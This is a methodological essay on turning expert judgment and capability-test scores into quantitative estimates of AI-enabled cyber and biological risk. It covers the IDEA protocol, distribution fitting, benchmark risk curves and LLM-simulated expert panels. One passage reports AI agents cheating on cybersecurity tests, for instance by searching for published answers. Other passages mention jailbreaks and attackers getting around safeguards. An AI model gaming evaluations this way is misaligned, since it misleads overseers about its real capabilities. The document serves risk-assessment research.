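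Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, which stand in for the missing outcome. The 2022 tournament used it for long-run questions. Honest estimates do well if everyone expects the others to be honest and well informed. But a safety researcher who believes the probability is 0.44, and knows that the other group consists mostly of developers' staff, would score better by giving an answer close to 0.22. Participants may also settle on a well-known published figure because they expect others to do the same.

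A prediction of other people's opinions is also easy to mistake for a prediction about the world. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked what percentage of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid," and the average answer was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress but revised its report after a reader pointed out the error.

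### Recomputing the result without each group

An analyst can also leave out each group in turn to test whether any one group determines the result. Suppose 12 experts estimate the chance of access with a new AI system, and the other inputs to the extortion model stay the same. The full panel's average is 0.33, which gives an expected loss of $29.7 million a year.

| Group | Estimates | Group average | Yearly loss without this group |
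|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | 0.15, 0.21, 0.30 | 0.22 | $33.0 million |
| Safety organizations | 0.32, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.44 | $26.4 million |
| Security vendors | 0.28, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.36 | $28.8 million |
| University researchers | 0.18, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.30 | $30.6 million |

If a regulator requires extra safeguards above $28 million, the decision depends on the safety organizations, because the estimate falls below the limit without them. This justifies examining their arguments but not discarding their answers, since they may have seen tests that the others have not. Leaving out both the developers' staff and the safety organizations gives $29.7 million again, because their differences from the average cancel. But this balance depends on how many people from each group were invited. With six developers' employees instead of three, and the same group average, the full panel's result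 would have been $27.7 million, and the regulator would not have required the safeguards.

Leaving out any three experts changes the estimate somewhat, so the analyst should compare the effect of leaving out the safety organizations with what chance would produce. Of the 220 ways to leave out three of the 12 experts, only nine, including leaving out the safety group itself, lower the estimate by at least as much. This suggests a real difference between groups, although testing four groups gives four chances of finding such a difference by chance. With SaferAI's nine experts, each group would be even smaller.

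Lurie and colleagues ran this kind of check on 76 FDA votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. Some of those changes occur only because fewer people are voting. Removing three people from a unanimous panel of ten, for example, cuts the margin from ten votes to seven. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, however, 93 percent of votes by advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers favored the drugs, compared with 56 percent of votes by advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

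Lurie objected to using the check as an excuse for tolerating conflicts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, he argued that nobody would accept conflicted jurors just because the verdict would have been the same without them. The check also misses any bias that all the groups share, because that bias remains when one group is left out.

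## Running the interviews and turning answers into distributions

The final numbers depend on how the session runs and how the analyst converts the experts' answers into distributions. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts answer privately, discuss their answers, and answer privately again. The analyst then combines the second set of answers mathematically.

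### A session from start to finish

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for the elicitation. Much of the preparation goes into the questions, which must specify the time, place and units. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends that two outside specialists check the questions for ambiguity before the panel sees them.

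The session opens with a briefing. SaferAI gives its experts the full risk model, background data, advice on forecasting and a few simple calibration exercises. Jiang and colleagues suggest a practice question on an unrelated subject, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, so that experts learn the format before their answers count.

Each expert then answers the real questions alone. Before the discussion, the analyst plots all the answers without names, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. A facilitator asks why the answers differ, and the experts then give their final estimates in private. They may keep their first answers.

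Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes of discussion was enough for two quantities. SaferAI's ransomware model required 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers per round. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so SaferAI had its experts answer in their own time over several weeks and brought them together only for the discussion.

The discussion often reveals that people understood a question differently. In a test of IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, one participant first estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute tow, then corrected this to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Without the discussion, that one answer would have dominated the group's average.

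### Discussion and consensus

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, an older method in which experts see a summary of the group's answers, revise their own, and repeat this until the answers converge. In Delphi, the experts never talk to one another. SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also starts with individual estimates but then brings the experts together to agree on a single distribution. The table follows the descriptions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

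| | Classical Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Summaries of answers only | Discussion, usually face to face | Discussion, in person or remote |
| Agreement | Expected after several rounds | The aim of the discussion | Not required |
| Final result | The answer the group converges on | One distribution for the group | A mathematical combination of private answers |

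If a SHELF group can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views, so the result may be a distribution that none of the experts holds. Delphi studies have set the threshold for "consensus" anywhere from 51 to 80 percent agreement, so a consensus there can also involve less agreement than the word suggests. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

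Keeping experts apart limits how much they influence one another for reasons other than evidence. The review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) counts reduced social pressure as one of Delphi's main strengths over other group methods. But discussion lets experts explain why they disagree, which a summary of numbers can't show.

The reef test gives some evidence that discussion helps. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, divided 76 participants into eight groups and later checked their answers to 13 questions. The 58 people who completed both rounds changed a median of three best guesses each, and these changes typically moved the guess closer to the truth about two times in three. At 80 percent confidence, the typical group's ranges contained the truth for nine of the 13 questions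 before the discussion and ten afterward. However, the study had no control group that revised its answers without a discussion, so a second look at the questions may have been enough to produce the gain.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that in early studies IDEA did well against prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. None of this shows that IDEA is more accurate than SHELF or Delphi on questions about AI risk. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can compare protocols' accuracy where there are few data to check the answers against. SaferAI has a practical reason to prefer IDEA. Its model keeps each expert's answers together, which would be impossible with a single consensus distribution for each node.

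Discussion can also create agreement that depends on who was in the room. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a two-hour pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with the help of AI. For each of five test tasks, they assumed that it was the hardest one the AI system could solve. They worked in two groups with the same materials, and had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate. For the second-hardest task, five people gave these answers:

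| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Second group | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

The first group concluded that many criminals have limited skills, so a system this capable would help them a great deal. The second concluded that neat puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware. Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but increased it between them. Five people are too few to show that this is typical, but an analyst who had run only one of the groups would have seen near-unanimity and probably trusted it. Running two separate discussions takes little extra effort and gives some warning that agreement within a group may be misleading.

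### Four questions for one number

People tend to be overconfident when they give ranges. If an analyst asks for ranges that are 90 percent likely to contain the truth, the truth falls outside them much more than one time in ten. IDEA therefore doesn't ask for a range at a fixed level of confidence. Murray and colleagues ask four questions about each value, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
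2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the range contains the true value?

The best guess comes third because people who start with it tend to choose limits close to it. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about how the value could be very low or very high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless ones, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. The confidence scale starts at 50 percent because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

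The main evidence that this reduces overconfidence is a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, which Hemming and colleagues cite. It found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst rescaled their ranges afterward. The reef results suggest that some overconfidence remains, since in the first round, ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time did so 69 percent of the time.

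Experts also differ in how they use ranges. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain and give a wider range. For each of SaferAI's nine experts, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. It doesn't show who was right, because an outlier with a narrow range may know something the others don't.

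Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when asking for the probability of a single event, such as whether a particular law will pass. The law will either pass or not, so there is no true probability for the range to contain, and people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. All four questions make sense for the chance of access in the extortion model because it is the share of many attempts that succeed, which someone with complete records could calculate.

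### Wording and numerical anchors

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies wherever possible, because people misunderstand them less often than percentages. Asking "Out of 200 attempts, how many gain access?" also reminds the expert to include failed attempts in the total. Jiang and colleagues ask doctors about "20 patients you see" to keep the question close to their everyday experience. But such a small group limits precision, because the lowest answer above zero is 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

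That matters for rare events with large losses, where odds such as "1 in 1,000" are a better format. Suppose one successful extortion attack in 1,000 also shuts down the victim's customers and costs an extra $500 million. This adds $0.5 million to the mean loss per success, or $6 million a year. An expert who thinks in whole percentages might round the chance up to 1 percent, which would raise the added loss to $60 million a year, or down to zero, which would remove it. The analyst can offer a list of odds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, though the list's range may influence the answer.

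Small ambiguities also matter. In the pilot, experts wanted to know whether an AI system that "can solve" a task does so once or consistently, and they answered on different assumptions. SaferAI's later method defines "can solve" as solving the task more than nine times out of ten.

Any number in the question can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. SaferAI told the pilot's experts that the criminals' chance of success without AI was 25 percent. After discussing the easiest task, all seven gave answers between 25.5 and 30 percent. They may have believed that an AI system capable of that task would add almost nothing, or they may have anchored on the 25 percent.

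Suppose an expert believes that attackers gain access in 30 percent of attempts today and that a new AI system would raise this by half, to 45 percent. If the analyst supplies a baseline of 20 percent, the expert may raise that by half and answer 30 percent. The extortion model then gives $27 million a year with AI instead of $40.5 million, and the analyst never learns that the expert disputes the baseline.

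Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until after the first estimates. SaferAI provides its data at the start, and Jiang and colleagues send experts a file of evidence before the session. Both approaches have drawbacks. Experts without data, for example, may have little to reason from. An analyst can get most of the benefits of both by asking for the expert's own baseline first, then showing the data, and only then asking about AI.

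Question order can have a similar effect. The pilot presented its tasks from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. SaferAI later gave its experts all the task descriptions at once, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this could also encourage steadily rising answers. Giving different experts the tasks in different orders would show how large the effect is.

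### From answers to distributions

Two experts who give the same range with different levels of confidence disagree about how uncertain the value is. To compare ranges in the discussion, the analyst rescales them to a common level, such as 80 percent:

new distance from best guess = old distance × 80 / stated confidence

Suppose two experts both give a best guess of 0.20 for access and a range of 0.10 to 0.35. One is 60 percent confident in the range, so it widens to 0.07 to 0.40, while the other is 90 percent confident, so it narrows to 0.11 to 0.33. If rescaling produces an impossible limit, such as a negative probability, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible value. In the reef test, Hemming and colleagues used this simple rule to draw the graphs and encouraged participants to change any range that no longer matched their beliefs.

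A risk model needs a full distribution, because it draws random values from each node to calculate the total. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and also underlies InterBeta. Its alpha and beta determine both its peak and its mean:

peak = (alpha − 1) / (alpha + beta − 2)

mean = alpha / (alpha + beta)

If an expert's best guess for access is 0.20, and they are 80 percent confident that it is between 0.10 and 0.35, a beta distribution with an alpha of 4 and a beta of 13 fits well. It peaks at the best guess and has 80 percent of its area in the expert's range. Its mean is higher, at 0.235, because the curve extends further above the peak than below it. Using the mean instead of the best guess raises the model's results from 12 successes and $18 million a year to 14 successes and $21 million.

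This fit treats the best guess as the most likely value, or mode. Murray and colleagues do the same, citing research that experts tend to report the mode. IDEA doesn't define the best guess, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as what the expert expects to happen on average, which is the mean. If the best guess is the mean, the model should use 0.20 and the total stays at $18 million. The analyst can resolve this by telling the experts whether to give the mode or the mean.

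Quantities such as losses have no natural upper limit, so SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum, a, and a maximum, b. With m for the most likely value:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks the average loss per successful attack is most likely $1 million, and certainly between $0.5 million and $4.5 million. The mean is (0.5 + 4 + 4.5) / 6 = $1.5 million, as in the running example. The weight of 4 on the most likely value comes from convention, not from the expert. A triangular distribution, which weights all three values equally, would give a mean of $2 million and a yearly loss of $24 million.

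The limits a and b are absolute, so the analyst should not set them to the expert's lowest and highest plausible values without adjustment. If the expert were only 80 percent confident in the range from $0.5 million to $4.5 million, a PERT distribution with limits of zero and $10 million would fit, with about a tenth of the curve on each side of the range. Its mean is $2.3 million, which gives $28 million a year. SaferAI adjusts a and b in this way to match the stated confidence. The four questions don't cover whether a value outside the range is more likely to be above or below it, so the analyst has to assume an answer or ask a fifth question.

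### When a narrower range lowers the risk

The mean depends on the limits, so an expert can change the estimated risk without changing the best guess. The table uses absolute limits and 12 successes a year.

| Minimum, most likely and maximum loss | Mean loss | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million, $1 million, $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $18 million |
| $0.8 million, $1 million, $1.6 million | $1.07 million | $12.8 million |
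| $0.9 million, $1.2 million, $1.8 million | $1.25 million | $15 million |

The first two experts agree on the most likely loss, but the second expert's total is almost a third lower. If the first row is the baseline and the third is the estimate with AI assistance, AI seems to reduce the yearly loss by $3 million, even though the expert thinks it makes the most likely loss 20 percent larger.

Something similar happened in two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk with the AI systems of the time was lower than the baseline. These estimates came from language models SaferAI had prompted to act as experts. Murray and colleagues give two reasons, which worked together. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is a claim about the world. They also often gave narrower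 and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the mean wherever the baseline was strongly skewed. To separate the two effects, an analyst could recalculate the AI-assisted risk using ranges with the same shape as the baseline's.

A narrower range can be correct, since an expert might have good reason to think that AI would make losses more predictable. To check, the analyst can show the expert the fitted curve and its mean next to the baseline's and ask whether AI would lower the average loss. If the expert says no, they can widen the range.

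Even a carefully fitted range can miss the worst cases. Murray and colleagues explain that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individual attacks, so they probably underestimate total harm when a few extreme attacks cause much of it. They recommend modeling such attacks separately. In the extortion model, that would mean one node for ordinary losses and another for the 1-in-1,000 attack that costs an extra $500 million.

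## Estimating harm from the results of capability tests

An analyst must still connect the expert estimates to a particular AI system, and test scores are usually the main evidence about a new one. SaferAI tells experts the hardest test task that an AI system can reliably solve, then asks for the probability that attackers using the system would complete a given step. Repeating the question for harder and harder tasks gives a curve relating capability to risk. When a new system comes out, the analyst finds its place on the curve and reads off the probability.

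A curve for access in the extortion model might look like this. Its measure of difficulty is first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve the task in a hacking competition.

| First solve time of the hardest task solved | Chance of access | Successes per year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.20 | 12 | $18 million |
| 1 hour | 0.25 | 15 | $22.5 million |
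| 4 hours | 0.35 | 21 | $31.5 million |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 30 | $45 million |

If a new system's hardest task took the fastest team 2.5 hours, interpolating linearly between the neighboring rows gives a probability of 0.30, or 18 successes and $27 million in harm, without any new answers from the experts. But the method assumes that a system able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, and that performance on the tasks is informative about real attacks.

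### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the method in its March 2025 pilot. In the pilot's scenario, criminals trick someone at a large American company into letting them in, then must create and install malware. Murray and colleagues asked experts only about the malware step and told them to assume the criminals had full access to the AI system.

SaferAI invited 20 specialists in security and AI, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after an hour. The other seven answered every question, but SaferAI discarded answers from two who had misunderstood them. SaferAI chose the five tasks from Cybench for their relevance to malware and their range of difficulty, with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. Professional forecasters had estimated the 25 percent baseline in another study.

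The table shows the average final answers of the two discussion groups, calculated from the published estimates.

| First solve time | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that models able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. Neither group's average for the hardest task is within the second range. That range is a compromise between two opinions about whether neat puzzles resemble real attacks, and testing more models on the same puzzles would not settle the disagreement.

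The curve is also nearly flat between the second and third tasks, although the third took the fastest team about three times as long. One expert thought the third task called for patience more than creativity. Completion time is therefore only a rough measure of a task's difficulty.

### Curves for a whole attack

The December 2025 study extended the method to all ten factors of its ransomware model. Discussion among the nine experts helps to explain why they disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. On the number of attackers, some argued that AI could not remove the main barrier to entry, which is acceptance by an established ransomware group. One such group had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available code. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could speed up the slow technical work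 but disagreed about whether criminals would risk the extra attention. A hacking test provides almost no evidence about either dispute.

The probability curves had different shapes. The experts expected the probability of gaining access to barely change while an AI system could do only easy tasks, then jump once it could break into real software. Their estimates of the chance that the victim pays were among those that varied most, because many experts could not tell whether a system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. Murray and colleagues report that most abilities improved together in earlier models, so a model that was good at programming was usually good at negotiating too. Newer training methods can produce a system that is excellent at technical work but not much better at writing. A curve could therefore stop being accurate with the next generation of AI.

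Estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to the steps it informs, or the five tasks SaferAI picked from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

### Turning a score into a place on the curve

Developers often publish only an overall score, but the curve requires the hardest task a model can solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20 tasks. SaferAI counted the tasks that Anthropic left out as failures, which lowered the score to 48 percent of 42 tasks. It then assumed that the model had solved the easiest 48 percent, which put the model's limit at a first solve time of 45 minutes. But the human panel had judged only five tasks, and the hardest one within this limit had a first solve time of 11 minutes. The panel's estimate for "current AI" therefore applies to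 a weaker system than SaferAI intended.

For BountyBench, SaferAI ranked 47 tasks by difficulty with the help of language models. OpenAI's Codex had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. SaferAI credited Codex with the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks, so the experts' estimates describe a system quite unlike it. SaferAI acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect. The human panel's nearest task is also ranked 13 in one part of the study and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, SaferAI should have selected the third-easiest task under its rule.

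Other tests confirm that AI systems don't always solve easier tasks before harder ones. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran four agent programs, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, on 33 Cybench tasks. In SaferAI's ranking of the tasks from easiest to hardest, none of the programs solved the 13th or 14th, but three solved the 33rd. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise notes that how long a task takes humans does not always match how hard it is for models.

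### When systems reach the top of the test

The best systems have since reached or approached the maximum score on both tests. According to *CT0* (2026), the best Cybench scores rose from under 20 percent to above 80 percent in two years, and the full tasks no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Anthropic reported nearly 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the test saturated (Kouremetis, *Every Model Cheats*, 2026). On BountyBench, where SaferAI had used a score of 12.5 percent, a specialized system described in *Antiproof* (2026) detected 44 of 46 software flaws. The previous best result known to its developers was 20 percent.

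The estimates at the top of the curve can still be accurate after saturation, but their use changes. The pilot's 40 to 65 percent was a forecast about hypothetical models. Such models now exist, so someone could in principle check the forecast against real attacks, although SaferAI found very little data on how often individual steps succeed. The curve also stops distinguishing between new systems. In the extortion example, a system that can barely solve the 8-hour task and a far stronger successor would both get 0.50. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can reliably complete doubles every few months. At that rate, the part of the example curve between four and eight hours would be useful for only a few months.

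A score near the top can also overstate ability. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity test and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published answers. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. Estimates for Cybench itself vary widely. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs it examined, whereas *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six models and classified only 62 percent of successes as genuine for the median model. The two studies used different definitions, since a shortcut is not always cheating. An analyst should at least read the logs before placing a system on the curve.

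A harder test can extend the curve, but experts then have to answer new questions. *ExploitBench* (2026) grades how far an AI system gets in exploiting known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. In its May 2026 results, only one of eight public models got past the middle levels, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview reached full control of the program in 18 cases. These levels are easier to relate to an attack than solve times, because each describes something an attacker would need to do.

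### Test scores and the risk of an epidemic

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked how test results would change the chance of a final harm, without asking about the separate steps leading to it. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had achieved a particular test result in early 2026.

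The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent without conditions. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

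It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is now 1.5 percent. Suppose one expert held both median views. With p as the chance that AI meets the condition, and r as the risk if it does not:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r cannot be negative, p can be at most 20 percent. If p is 10 percent, r is about 0.17 percent. The 1.5 percent estimate therefore applies to a scenario that such an expert considered unlikely, in which AI had advanced years faster than expected. Some of the increase may reflect what that pace implies about the AI systems of 2028, rather than what a system with this score can do. An expert who saw the result arrive so early could reasonably raise the estimate because they now expect faster progress, or lower it because they decide the test was easier than it looked.

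Another pair of answers suggests the same thing. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly less than for the test result. Yet making the virus is a dangerous practical ability, while the test measures only knowledge that might contribute to one. The difference is small and could be noise, but it suggests that the experts did not treat the test result simply as a step toward the practical ability.

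The estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent if two kinds of safeguards were in place. Developers would have to keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A trial of what people can do with AI should be a better guide to risk than a test of what AI knows. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. In the actual trial, 5.2 percent of novices with AI completed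 the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, even though an AI model had already matched the virologists on their test.

### Righetti's model of a biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) fills in the steps between such a trial and deaths, considering only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. The estimate applies if a randomized trial shows that AI enables a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

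The model has six parameters. The table gives separate values for people with a relevant doctorate, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else in the model.

| Parameter | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| Share able to make such a virus | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop | Varies by group | Same |
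| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people capable of an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are graduates without a specialist doctorate, and Righetti assumes they are much less likely to try. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people want to cause an epidemic, which no test of an AI system can measure.

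The ranges are very wide. With the AI capabilities, the 90 percent interval for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The central figures appear to be medians from a simulation, and in a distribution this skewed the mean could be around four times the median. So the 12,000 additional deaths that Righetti reports may be far below the mean, even if every input is right.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These estimates are weaker confirmation than agreement between independent models, because the analysis they reviewed already contained Righetti's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar rise, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but for a different outcome. Righetti counts only epidemics that very small groups cause deliberately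 and that kill more than 10,000 people.

### A score is different from a release

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much the release would change the risk. The curves instead show how high the risk is if attackers have a system with a certain score. A system reaching that score is also evidence that rivals are close behind, that AI progress has reached a certain stage, and that defenders may soon have similar tools.

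Suppose a new system can solve the 8-hour task. If attackers get it, the expected loss in the extortion model is $45 million a year, compared with $18 million without AI. The developer might conclude that release would cost $27 million. But suppose there is a two-in-three chance that attackers will get an equally capable system from a rival anyway. Withholding the new system then leaves an expected loss of $36 million:

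2/3 × $45 million + 1/3 × $18 million = $36 million

Release adds $9 million to that. If safeguards keep two-thirds of attackers from using the system, and the rival's system has no safeguards, release adds $3 million.

Developers can use this reasoning to excuse a release. If three developers have equally capable systems, and any one release would give attackers what they need, each can say that its own release makes no difference once another developer has released. But if none of them released, the loss would stay at $18 million instead of rising to $45 million. A regulator setting a rule for every developer should use the $27 million difference, even though it overstates the effect of a single release.

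The loss also depends on what defenders do. If companies used the same system to fix their software first and cut the chance of access from 0.50 to 0.30, the loss would be $27 million. SaferAI left such responses out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may no longer be true two years after a release, even if it is in the first months, so an estimate should include a date.

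Access can also differ between two versions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone and blocks many requests about hacking and biology. It also describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. A curve based only on the model's ability would give both versions the same risk. SaferAI suggests multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that attackers get unrestricted access, but it left this factor out of its own risk models because determined attackers could get around most safeguards.

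An analyst can avoid much of the confusion by asking experts to estimate the risk for the same date under two scenarios, one in which the developer releases the system and one in which it withholds it. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect of the release. Experts can also explain what they assumed about rivals and defenders in each scenario.

### Abilities that tests miss or count twice

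A test can also understate what attackers could do with a system. The four agent programs in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* each solved between 7 and 15 of the 33 tasks, and together they solved 17. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* found that adding agent software to a model improved its results more than moving to the next generation of models did. An evaluator who uses weak agent software may therefore place a system a generation too low on the curve.

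SaferAI's focus on tasks that a system solves reliably can have the same effect. A task that the system solves only 30 percent of the time may not count. But an attacker who can try ten times undetected has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Reliability matters more at steps where a single failure alerts the defenders.

Using several tests helps cover different abilities but can count the same ability twice. Suppose a high Cybench score would justify doubling the odds of access, and so would a high BountyBench score. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a baseline probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. Doubling the odds once gives a probability of 0.33 and a yearly loss of $30 million. Doubling them twice gives 0.50 and $45 million. If both tests mostly measure the same general skill, the second score adds very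 little information and the lower estimate is closer to the truth.

Asking experts about two tests together would turn five levels into 25 combinations for every factor. SaferAI avoids this by tying each factor to a single test, but that ignores the results of the other. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling the underlying ability that the scores share, or asking only about the combinations that would matter for risk. The scores of existing systems can shorten the list further, since a system that solves nearly all of one test is unlikely to fail nearly all of a similar one.

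## Using language models in place of human experts

SaferAI's nine risk models need thousands of estimates, and its one human panel took weeks or months to supply the estimates for a single model. Murray and colleagues therefore also used simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists would. *Scalable Delphi*, a study by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, put SaferAI's ransomware questions to a panel of five simulated experts for two rounds. This took 11 minutes with either model tested, and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If the panel's answers were good enough, an analyst could rerun it whenever a new AI system came out.

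### How a simulated panel works

The analyst first assembles an evidence packet with the same material a human panel would receive: the question, the definitions, the baseline and the AI system's test results. Each simulated expert also gets a persona, a description of the specialist it should answer as. One of SaferAI's five personas describes the leader of a "red team" (a group that companies hire to attack their own networks) who cares most about what works in practice. An earlier study used 50 short profiles, such as one of a macroeconomist, but SaferAI wrote fewer, more detailed ones to save computing time.

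SaferAI prompts the model to work through the question in stages, as Murray and colleagues explain. The model first analyzes the test task and describes how a system able to solve it could help an attacker, because the test's description of a task is sometimes only a sentence long. In response to a second prompt, the model gives the lowest and highest plausible values, checks for over- or underconfidence, and considers the practical implications of the estimate. It then gives its final number and summarizes its reasons.

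A language model's answers vary from run to run and with small changes in the question's wording, so one answer is not enough. SaferAI used a setting that makes answers more varied, took one answer from each of five personas and averaged them. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asked for each estimate in 100 different wordings and kept the whole spread of answers.

Lorenz and Fritz add a Delphi-style feedback round in which another language model, acting as mediator, summarizes the estimates and arguments. SaferAI also tried a second round but dropped it because the estimates hardly improved.

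In the extortion model, the packet might give the baseline of 0.20 for access and describe a new AI system. If the five personas answer 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, the average is 0.31, and the model gives about 19 successes and $28 million a year.

### People and models on the same questions

SaferAI compared estimates from human and simulated expert panels on its ransomware model, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70 percent.

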